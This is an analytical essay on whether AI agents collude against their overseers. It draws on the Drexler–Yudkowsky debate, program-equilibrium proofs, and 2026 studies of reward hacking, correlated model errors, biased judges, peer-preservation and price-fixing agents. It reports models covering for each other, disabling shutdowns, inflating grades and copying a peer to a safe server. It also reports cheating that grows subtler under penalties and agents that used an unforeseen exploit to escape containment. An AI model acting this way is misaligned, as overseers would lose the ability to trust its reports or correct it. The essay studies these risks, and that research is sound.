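Drexler and Buterin agree that collusion depends on conditions that a designer can change. Both would divide functions among separate parties and limit what potential colluders can learn about each other. MACI prevents a briber from learning whether a voter kept a promise, and Drexler's limits on what AI systems can observe would similarly prevent a proposer from learning whether a critic had cooperated.

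Blockchain designers have to accept participants who have their own histories, friends and private means of communication. They can change the incentives for voting or for betraying other colluders, but they can't erase a voter's memory or stop two validators from meeting privately. AI developers have far more control over their systems, and Drexler's argument uses that control. His conditions work partly by keeping systems from finding or understanding each other, so they require no deposit and depend less on participants wanting money.

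But Drexler's approach depends heavily on that control. A validator who finds a new way to talk to other validators still faces a fine for signing contradictory entries. AI systems that find an unplanned channel, as the July agents did, may undo several of Drexler's conditions at once, because a shared message board gives them communication, memory and common knowledge. Some of Buterin's tools could still deter collusion then, if the agents had something to lose.

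Adding participants also has different effects in the two approaches. Austgen and colleagues found that spreading votes among more people can make large-scale bribery more likely, because a briber needs only a majority of the votes and small voters sell theirs cheaply. Drexler also prefers many participants, but in his proposal a warning from a single AI critic is meant to be enough. A developer who used many critics but decided by majority vote could end up with the weakness that Austgen and colleagues describe.

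Buterin's and Drexler's approaches are hardest to reconcile on memory. Buterin's penalties need participants who will still be around to pay them, and a reputation for honesty matters only if others remember it. Drexler would have systems make each decision without memory of the past or anticipation of the future, so that colluders cannot return favours or take revenge. A designer could combine the two by letting the overseer keep a full record of each system's conduct while the systems remember nothing of one another. The overseer could then withdraw an unreliable model, though the threat of withdrawal would not deter a system that neither remembers nor anticipates anything.

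## The argument that capable AI systems will collude anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, replied to Drexler in the online discussion of the 2022 post. He described 20 systems, each much smarter than any person, that would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, and saw "a certain hubris in imagining that you can get them to defect". He did not claim to know how they would cooperate, but suggested that each might simulate a range of the systems it could be facing and cooperate if enough of them looked willing. He thought the details hardly mattered, because the 20 would see that mutual betrayal was bad for all of them and do something else.

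### A bargain between systems with different goals

One reader objected that AI systems with unrelated goals have no more reason to side with each other than with people. Yudkowsky replied that the systems need only something to gain from a deal, not similar goals. He endorsed another reader's example, in which two systems would rather kill everyone and flip a coin to decide which of them gets the universe than give people time to switch them both off.

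Two systems with different goals can still prefer to collude. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each values controlling the future at 100 points and doesn't care what its rival would do with it. The coin toss is then worth 50 points to each. If serving people faithfully is worth 10, both prefer the toss. The deal fails only if their goals directly conflict. If a rival's victory is as bad for a system as its own victory is good, the toss is worth half of 100 plus half of −100, which is zero, so both prefer to serve people faithfully. Yudkowsky accepted that two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but thought that building such a pair would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training gives anyone.

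Yudkowsky expected AI systems to leave people out of their deals, even if people offered deals of their own. He argued that the systems could predict one another's reasoning well enough to know which would keep a promise, and that people could not. He added that anyone who could predict an AI that well could bargain with a single AI and would not need a group of rival AIs to keep it honest.

The readers had some decent answers. One pointed out that people might ally with one system against the other, and that any pact between systems with conflicting long-term goals would last only until one was strong enough to break it. Another noted that developers stop using a model they catch lying. Each of the 20 systems would therefore risk another telling the truth and being the only one left running.

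The coin toss has the same problem. The loser has a strong incentive to break the deal, and a system that expects this may never agree to the toss. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on AI systems having some way to trust each other's commitments.

### Drexler's demand for a theorem

Drexler answered that "dismissing promising approaches calls for something like a theorem". He quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who shared his concern about neglected approaches and wanted people who worry about collusion to state their assumptions.

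Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof that capable AI systems would collude. He agreed that some possible set of 20 superintelligent systems must contain a traitor, but doubted that this alone would help humanity much. Some other possible set would be devoted to human welfare. Almost any coherent mind is possible, so he thought the harder question was which ones developers could actually produce by training "giant inscrutable matrices", his phrase for neural networks.

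That depends on what training produces, and Yudkowsky offered no evidence about this in the exchange. Drexler was right that the general claim about smart entities could not settle the question.

Yudkowsky also had a more specific objection that seems stronger. A system that checks other systems for deceit has to be good at reasoning about minds and deception, and a conspirator needs the same skills. He would rather build one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds, though he rated that plan's chances as poor too. The plan looks even less practical now that the leading models are general-purpose and learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about people deceiving each other. His objection to mutual checking still stands, but it is weaker when the checker's job is narrow, such as testing whether a wall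 can bear a load.

### Programs that read each other

Two results in game theory come close to the kind of theorem Drexler asked for. Both concern the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann and Ben each have to check the other's faulty work, once, and will never meet again:

| | Ben approves | Ben reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann approves** | 3 points each | Ann 0, Ben 4 |
| **Ann reports** | Ann 4, Ben 0 | 1 point each |

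Ann gets one point more by reporting Ben, whatever he does. Ben is in the same position, so both report and get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get if both approved. Game theorists usually regret this result and call mutual approval "cooperation", but an overseer would call it collusion and be glad that the players can't achieve it.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses for them. Ann might submit: "If the other program is word for word the same as this one, approve. Otherwise, report." If Ben submits the same text, both programs approve and each player gets 3 points. If he submits anything else, Ann's program reports him, and he gets 1 point at most. Neither can gain by switching programs, so the collusion is stable even though they meet only once and can't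 punish each other later. Tennenholtz proved that programs can stabilise any outcome in which each player gets at least what they could secure against hostile opponents.

Ann's program is easily confused, because a single extra space in Ben's version would make it report him. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz and five co-authors including Christiano and Yudkowsky, removed this weakness. Their program, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will approve, and approves only if it finds one. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but they do reach a decision:

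1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs approve.
2. Each program would find the proof, learn from it that the other approves, and approve as well.
3. The rules of arithmetic that the programs use are enough to establish this much: if such a proof exists, both programs approve.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that a system able to prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself.
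5. The proof therefore exists, both programs find it, and both approve.

The two programs don't need to share any code. FairBot never approves a program that reports it, provided that the arithmetic it relies on is sound. But it approves a naive program that approves everyone, so it misses the 4 points it could have earned by reporting that program. A refinement called PrudentBot also requires proof that the other program would report a program that always reports. PrudentBot approves FairBot and copies of itself, but takes advantage of the naive program by reporting it. People who can't read the code would be at a disadvantage in dealing with such programs, because they couldn't make their own choices depend on the code.

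### Whether present models meet the assumptions

Both results assume that each program can read the other's full source code and that this code is what will run. FairBot also needs opponents simple enough to prove things about, and its basic version has unlimited time to search for proofs. Andrew Critch later proved a similar result for programs with limited search time.

Present AI models are not like this. A large model consists of a huge number of numerical settings, and nobody can prove from them what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. An agent normally has no access to its own settings, let alone another agent's. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and everything it has read since it started.

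Agents that run on the same model come closer to meeting the conditions for Tennenholtz's version, because they may know or guess that they are copies. But an agent can't verify that a message comes from a copy, and an overseer could send decoy messages. Even a real copy may have different instructions.

A good prediction could perhaps replace a proof. Suppose Ben can partly tell what kind of agent Ann is. He approves with probability *p* if she is the kind that approves and *q* if she is the kind that reports. Approving then brings Ann 3*p* points on average, and reporting brings her 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*. Approving is better if *p* exceeds *q* by more than 1/3. If Ben approves 70% of the time when Ann is an approver and 30% when she is a reporter, she expects 2.1 points from approving and 1.9 from reporting. If those rates are 60% and 40%, she expects 1.8 and 2.2, so reporting is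 better.

Even a rough ability to read the other system's intentions could therefore be enough, which supports Yudkowsky's argument. But this works only if Ann can't fake her intentions. If she can pass for an approver and then report Ben, his chance of approving is the same whatever she does, so reporting always earns her one more point. Systems that are good at deceiving people may also be good at deceiving each other, and nobody knows whether detection or deception will improve faster as AI advances.

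The theorems also do not make collusion inevitable. Two programs that always report are as stable as two that collude, and the theorems do not show that collusion is the more likely outcome. They do show that preventing repeated dealings is not enough to rule out collusion between systems that can inspect each other's workings. Drexler's conditions are meant to prevent that inspection. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a superhuman intelligence could get around those conditions by inference alone, and neither theorem addresses that question.

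### Training cooperation in

In practice, the July agents needed no proofs because they could message each other. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, shares the company's view that the agents' habit of cooperating carried over from training. He discussed this in a September podcast interview, *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026). The journalist 许 gives a detailed account in Chinese in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！* ("88 hours equal 4,000 years of one person's thinking!").

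By this account, Brown thought the core problem was that the models had misaligned values, not that there were many models. He also blamed weak containment, the failure to turn on monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, and a general tendency to underestimate AI.

Capable models do not seem to have been inclined to collude at first. Brown has said that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. According to Understanding AI, the models seemed to prefer working alone, and Brown called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". This counts against the idea that intelligence alone leads systems to work together. The evidence is mixed, though, because Brown mainly attributed the later change in behaviour to the models becoming more general and powerful.

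Brown defends training agents to cooperate because he thinks the alternative is to train them as opponents who deceive each other. With highly cooperative agents, he argues, a developer at least faces one alignment problem instead of a thousand. He adds that people at OpenAI still disagree about this.

Relying on shared values does simplify the problem, but it makes everything depend on one solution. If those values turn out to be wrong, few agents will be left to object. Brown's alternative also seems more extreme than necessary, since a developer can reward a critic for finding faults without teaching it to lie. However, a system whose plans must get past the critic may learn to hide the plans' faults, which is close to what Yudkowsky feared.

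### When penalties teach better cheating

Christiano made a broader case for starting with training in three lectures in Toronto that began on 9 November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself. In the published summary, he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

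MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an Italian news report ("The risk of a takeover by artificial intelligence"), omits the summary's "sometimes" and says that punishment leads to more careful cheating. That would make every penalty useless, which is more than the summary claims.

The following example shows how a penalty can backfire. In training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose an attempt that passes earns 1 point, a failure earns nothing, and a cheat that the developer catches costs 1 point:

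| Kind of attempt | Result | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Passes 20% of the time | 0.2 |
| Crude cheat | Caught 90% of the time | −0.8 |
| Subtle cheat | Caught 10% of the time | 0.8 |

Training on these scores removes the crude cheat, so the developer sees cheating fall, but it favours the subtle cheat over honest work. To make honesty the better choice, the developer would have to raise the penalty above 7 points, or above 79 points if the developer catches only 1% of subtle cheats. A penalty that large would do a lot of damage whenever the developer wrongly accused an honest attempt.

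A penalty does not always lead to subtle cheating, because training can only reinforce what a model happens to try. If the penalty comes early and the model never tries the subtle method, it may learn to work honestly. Experiments are needed to measure how often each outcome occurs.

If an overseer penalises agents for messages that openly plan a cover-up, it will see fewer such messages, but the agents may have stopped colluding or may have found a less obvious way to do it. Brown has a similar worry about penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning. He thinks that each time developers act on what they read there, they put a little pressure on the model to hide it. He also described a model that is given a mathematics problem and a folder containing the answer. The model leaves the folder alone because it recognises a trap, so the tester learns very little from its good behaviour.

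Researchers at the company Goodfire are trying to penalise an AI model's inclination to misbehave. Booth describes their method, which Goodfire presented on 5 November 2026, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. Under ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire then trained a small program, called a probe, to detect the internal activity that accompanies cheating, and used its signal as part of the reward. The company says this sharply reduces cheating. If the result holds for larger models, developers could penalise cheating without having to catch a model in the act. So far Goodfire has tried the method only on models about 1/300 the size of the leading ones, and a larger model might learn to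 cheat without setting off the probe.

### Whether good motives would be enough

People who want to fix motives first can point out that societies don't rely mainly on police either. *how on earth did openai train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI training to upbringing. Children first imitate the people around them, then adults teach them how to behave, and the law deals with those for whom neither worked. OpenAI had turned off the equivalent of the law for its July test, so the test showed what the earlier stages had produced, and no agent told a human what was going on.

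The comparison is fair, but most societies still have police because some people turn out badly whatever their upbringing. Developers also can't yet tell whether a model has turned out well. Brown thinks models should cheat or scheme in close to 0% of tests, and that 1% is too high. At a rate of 1%, about 100 of 10,000 agents would be cheating or scheming at a time.

Agents that behave well alone may not behave well in a group. Bariach (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argues that building well-behaved models one at a time is not enough, because safety will also depend on the world they share. The Cooperative AI Foundation makes a related point about the July agents, which showed that a goal tied to one situation, such as a strong desire for a high score, can be dangerous when many agents go wrong together. Many classic accounts of AI catastrophe, including Yudkowsky's 20 systems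 with a universe to divide, instead assume agents that pursue a hidden goal wherever they are. A developer who tested only for lasting hidden goals could approve a model whose dangerous goal appears only in certain situations.

### Actions the designer did not foresee

Even a designer who understands the agents' motives has to guess what they can do. A proof that a rule resists collusion starts with a list of the actions open to each participant and the reward for each action, so it doesn't cover actions missing from the list. In the game between Ann and Ben, each could only approve or report. If Ann can also delete Ben's report before the overseer reads it, she may approve his work without fearing that he will report her, and the original reason for both to report no longer holds.

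Blockchain designers have repeatedly had to deal with ways to defeat their systems. Buterin saw that trusted hardware could defeat MACI, but the DAO's developers did not foresee the theft of its funds.

OpenAI did not expect the July attack either. MeteoWeb reports that the agents used a flaw in how Hugging Face handled HDF5 files, a common format for storing large datasets. Nobody designing an incentive scheme for test-takers would have thought to account for that exploit.

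A sufficiently clever group of agents would presumably find more such actions than its overseers could, so penalizing each known form of misconduct is a poor main defence against systems smarter than their designers.

Designers can limit the problem by allowing a short list of actions and blocking everything else, so they don't have to anticipate an endless range of possible crimes. Disconnecting a machine from the network blocks many forms of communication that its owner never thought of, and davidad's route-finding program rejects a false proof regardless of why an AI offered it. But these measures have to work as intended, and OpenAI's did not keep its agents off the internet. They also get harder to apply as the work gets more useful, since an agent that runs a company's computers needs access to them.

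### Barriers that only have to hold for now

Supporters of barriers can accept much of this and reply that the barriers only need to hold for systems near today's level, not for superintelligence, while people use those systems to help find something better. Yudkowsky said he could "definitely buy" that developers might keep relatively weak AI systems from cooperating, but he asked what anyone would do with them that would stop stronger systems from destroying the world six months later.

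Drexler replied that such systems could excel at limited tasks in engineering, planning and mock attacks. People could use them to build up physical defences before more dangerous systems existed. The defenders would move first, with far larger resources, and could restrict what later adversaries obtained. He compared this to "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor". One reader doubted that there would be time, because less careful researchers would build a single general system first unless the careful ones had something like 100 times the resources. The later success of general-purpose models lends this objection some support.

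Christiano partly supports the reply. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he says he expects that fixing the flaws that let models cheat and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to keep superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out the rest while improving each other.

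A few generations may not be long, since Brown puts the gap between releases of leading models at about two months, according to 许. Christiano sees roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) ("An OpenAI board member warned of a high risk") reports that in September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%. He calls all such figures subjective, and they are too uncertain to plan around. But if he is even roughly right, barriers provide useful time only if developers also slow down, as he thinks they probably should.

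The plan also relies on today's models to do the research that is supposed to make later models safe. If today's models colluded to hide flaws in that research, the barriers around them could appear to work while the flaws carried over into the next generation.

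## Do different AI models act independently?

A developer who fears that AI models will cover for each other can use models from different companies. This helps only if the models don't share faults or fail to report the same things. Drexler's readers had already doubted that models differ enough, since they are trained on much of the same text.

### When silence has a shared cause

When each of the 20 agents in the earlier example had an independent 90% chance of staying silent about a falsified result, staying silent was worth 6.8 points and reporting it was worth 20.

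Now suppose that a habit from training sometimes keeps all the agents silent at once, and that they otherwise decide independently as before. If the habit takes hold half the time, silence is worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 6.8 = 28.4 points, which beats the reward for reporting:

| Chance that all stay silent together | Value of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.8 | Report |
| 10% | 11.1 | Report |
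| 30% | 19.7 | Report |
| 50% | 28.4 | Stay silent |

The break-even point is about 31%. Part of the increase comes from each partner being more reliable, with a 95% chance of staying silent instead of 90%, but most comes from the agents acting together. If agents that decided independently had only an 80% chance of staying silent, each partner's overall chance would be 90%, as in the original example, and silence would still be worth about 25 points.

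Adding agents also helps less. With a 50% chance of shared silence, reporting becomes the better choice only with 27 agents, compared with 14 before. If the agents want the same outcome and each values success at the full 1,000 points, silence is worth at least 500 points however many agents the developer adds.

These payoffs are invented, but they show that a developer needs to know how often different models keep silent together. The available studies mostly measure other ways that models behave alike.

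### Copies with the same instructions

Agents that run on the same model are the clearest case of AIs not acting independently. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) put agents in groups of nine with eight jobs to complete. The agents tended to choose the same option, A, when they would have done better to spread out.

The researchers then put a number in each agent's instructions. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 5.1 jobs when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. The share of agents choosing A barely changed (160 of 216 with the same number, 158 with different numbers), but the choices were better spread within each group. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this difference.

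Gemini agents improved similarly, from 5.5 jobs to 7.25, while agents running on Haiku always chose A, regardless of the number they received. Small differences in instructions can therefore make copies of some models act less alike, but a developer can't rely on this for every model.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public ranking of AI models. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. On average, they did so 60% of the time. A second ranking, run by Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, which mostly had more options. There, models that both answered wrong picked the same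 option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Choosing another company's model removed only a small part of this overlap. On Helm, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company shared wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. On the Hugging Face ranking, the difference was nearly 7 points. More accurate models also had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

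Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of this agreement may be justified, because every employer should reject a weak applicant, but an applicant whom one model misjudged had far fewer independent chances than 20 employers would suggest.

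A team of reviewing models has the same weakness. Suppose two models each judge 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Now suppose they agree on 91%. Their error consistency, a standard measure, is then 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and perfect agreement. Both models are wrong on 5.5% of questions, and the second corrects fewer than half of the first one's mistakes instead of nine in ten.

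Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence in each option. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that a different model design may not be enough to reverse it.

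Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and answers to multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of how agents behave over days of work. The studies also measured honest mistakes rather than collusion, and two models that learned the same false fact might still report each other for cheating. But an overseer who relies on several reviewers gets the same clean report whether they collude to hide a flaw or all miss it.

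Shared weaknesses can also help someone trying to deceive the reviewers. In a 2025 talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, the security researcher Andy Zou reported that many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. An agent that found a way to mislead one monitor could try the same method on a monitor from another company.

### Judges that favour similar models

Developers often use a model to grade answers, and usually choose one that didn't write them so that it doesn't favour its own work. Goel and colleagues tested whether this precaution is enough. Nine judge models marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers separately gave the models multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its mistakes matched the judge's.

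Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Accurate models tend to resemble good judges, so the researchers also controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks was then 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

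Kim and colleagues found a simple mechanism that could produce much of this without any loyalty between models. A judge that gets a question wrong marks the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had gotten wrong themselves. This is a particular problem for a developer who wants an older model to review a newer one.

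### Models that protect one another

In 2026, a team led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, found that models from several developers would also break rules to keep another model running (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). In the experiments, a model at a fictional company had to grade another model's work or manage the files that stored that model. If it did the job properly, the company would shut the other model down. The researchers had not instructed it to prevent the shutdown.

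All seven models in the first version of the study tried to protect the other model at least some of the time, as did all eight in the later conference paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. They raised failing grades, changed settings to disable the shutdown, or copied the other model to a safe server. Some cheated on the grading only when they thought no one was watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the other model had been a good partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 typically refused the task openly, calling the shutdown "unethical", so the overseer could at least see that something was wrong.

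*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same general pattern, though its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade, and the models protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI. This makes a special loyalty among AI systems unlikely, but the models are still unreliable graders if they lie out of general kindness.

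The result matters for the 20 agents because an agent may lose more by reporting than it gains from its share of the prize. If an agent counts the shutdown of those it reports as a loss of more than about 13 points, staying silent is the better choice even when every agent decides independently. Models from different companies could all have this reluctance without discussing it.

The experiments also support Drexler's advice about memory. The models protected even partners with a record of poor cooperation, but they protected partners they had reason to trust much more. A developer could hide from graders both a model's record of cooperation and what will happen to it if it fails.

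### Where models differ

Other tests show large differences in how often models misbehave. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a loophole or breaking a rule instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

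OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places. Rates also varied widely among models from the same company. Google's newer Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, against 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Because the test is small, the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, but that can't account for the 62-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

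A separate test by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also found wide differences between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next most honest model, and 78% for Grok.

Models also have different weaknesses. Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two Gemini 4 models resisted best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Pairing one of these models with a model that rarely cheats might therefore cover more weaknesses than using two copies of either.

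But different rates don't prove that models go wrong independently. Suppose two models attempt the same runs. Their separate rates set limits on how often both cheat, and those limits can be far apart:

| Pair of models | Both cheat, if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.5% | 0% to 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2% | 0% to 4.1% |
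| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 14% to 51% |

For the first pair, the overlap hardly matters, because the rate at which both models cheat can't exceed the more honest model's rate. One very reliable model may therefore be more useful to a developer than several varied ones. For the second pair, both models might cheat in one run in 25 or almost never, and the published rates don't show which.

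A low cheating rate on one test may also not carry over to another. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models hacking tests with clear rules, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The five models included GPT-5.4, which is older than GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent that never cheats on its own task might still say nothing when it sees another agent cheat, which none of these tests measured.

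### What separation costs

Dividing work among separate agents can make the work worse. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. It used 77 scenarios in which users had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. Each team ran on a single model, so the results show the harm from separating agents. A developer who mixed models would probably face the same harm.

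The teams did worse in all four settings. In the computing scenarios, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. A team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. When groups ordered food or booked trips, the single agent met a user's special request about twice as often as the teams. Agents in a team nearly always sent the request to the agent that would place the order, but that agent often placed the order before the message arrived.

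Cutting off messages did not always lower success rates. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without a message channel and 69.5% with one. Drexler's narrow channels may therefore do little harm when a shared record gives agents the information they need, but a lot of harm when agents have to negotiate.

In the computing scenarios, larger teams also had fewer active agents. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so the average number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. Drexler wants many agents so that someone is likely to speak up, but if agents in a large group tend to leave things to the others, adding more could make that less likely.

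Paliskara and colleagues could often fix these failures. With stricter booking instructions, the Opus 5 clinic teams succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. When failed Opus 5 runs were repeated with a rule that made an agent read its messages before placing an order, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they were repeated without it. In the computing scenarios, a team leader helped at every team size. But a leader also gives a coalition a coordinator, which the July agents had to create for themselves.

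A developer might avoid much of the problem by letting one agent coordinate the work and using separate models only to check it, since the checkers wouldn't have to negotiate over a budget or a calendar. *Worse Together* did not test this arrangement. The checkers would also still need enough information about the work to notice its flaws.

### A test for shared silence

To find out whether different models stay silent in the same situations, researchers would have to give them the same opportunities to report. They could create 1,000 situations in which another agent has falsified a result, test five models separately in each one, and record which models tell the overseer. Suppose each model stays silent in 30% of the situations. If the models decide independently, all five should stay silent in only two or three of the 1,000. If they tend to stay silent in the same situations, the number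 could be as high as 300.

The researchers should then repeat the test with five copies of one model, and with five models from one company. Buterin made a similar comparison between validators with the same owner and random groups of validators. If models from different companies stay silent together almost as often as copies of one model do, buying from several companies adds little protection.

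The test would also have to distinguish models that can't recognize a false result from those that can but don't report it. Before each trial, or in a fresh copy of the model, researchers could ask directly whether the result is false. A model that recognizes the problem when asked but doesn't report it needs a better reason to do so, while one that can't recognize it needs different training or better tools. Some trials should tell the models that others are watching the same agent, since a model that reports reliably when alone may leave reporting to others in a group.

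Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and environment. If it also released the results of each run, anyone could check whether models from different companies cheat in the same scenarios, which would narrow the ranges in the table above.

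## Do rules, penalties and duties to report change what AI agents do?

Buterin's tools rely on participants having something to lose, but an AI agent may have no money, no lasting identity, and aims from training that fines would not change. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists other obstacles to policing AI agents as if they were companies. It can be hard to tell which agent caused a joint result, or to separate harmful collusion from useful teamwork, and agents may adapt to each new defence. Several research groups tested rules, fines and reporting on AI agents in 2026, mostly in simulated markets and programming tasks.

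### Written rules and enforced fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of written rules with enforced ones. In its experiment, AI agents ran two rival firms that sold the same two goods in a Cournot market. In each round the firms chose how much of each good to make, and the price fell as their combined output rose. The firms could avoid competing by each making a different good. The agents could not message each other, but they saw the last 30 rounds of results and kept notes.

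Some pairs of agents had no rules, and others had a written ban on collusion in their instructions. For a third set, a program watched output and market shares for signs of collusion. It responded with a warning, then with fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort with suspension from the market. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the other two, and ran each condition 90 times:

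| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average severity, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban made little difference overall. Grok-4 Fast pairs colluded less under it, but GPT-5 Mini pairs colluded more. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so buying models from two companies would not have reduced collusion here.

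The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so the fines did not work through threat alone. Their size and the chance of being caught both matter. For example, a firm might earn $700 in a round by competing and $1,000 by colluding. If the program always catches collusion, a 35% fine leaves the firm $650, so competing pays better. If the program catches it only half the time, colluding earns $825 on average. A 75% fine would cut that average to $625, and competing would pay better again.

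The result has two weaknesses. The program fined firms for much the same patterns of output and market share that the researchers used to score collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid those patterns rather than to stop colluding. Their total profits fell by only 16%, and the fines themselves may explain some of that. The agents also had instructions to maximise profit, so fines mattered because they reduced profit. That is a fair model of an agent that sets prices for a company, but a poor one of the July agents, some of which risked their own scores for the group.

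### Price fixing without instructions

AI agents also keep prices high when nobody asks them to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) summarises the best-known experiment, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. GPT-4 agents set prices for two rival firms over 300 rounds, with no way to communicate. Told to maximise long-run profit, they settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. Agents warned not to undermine profitability came close to monopoly profits, while agents reminded that lower prices sell more goods charged less. When the researchers inserted worries about a price war into the agents' notes, prices rose.

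*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that later models also raise prices. Agents that cared about future profits raised them by 57% on GPT-5-mini and by 22% on DeepSeek-R1. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did little to prevent the increases.

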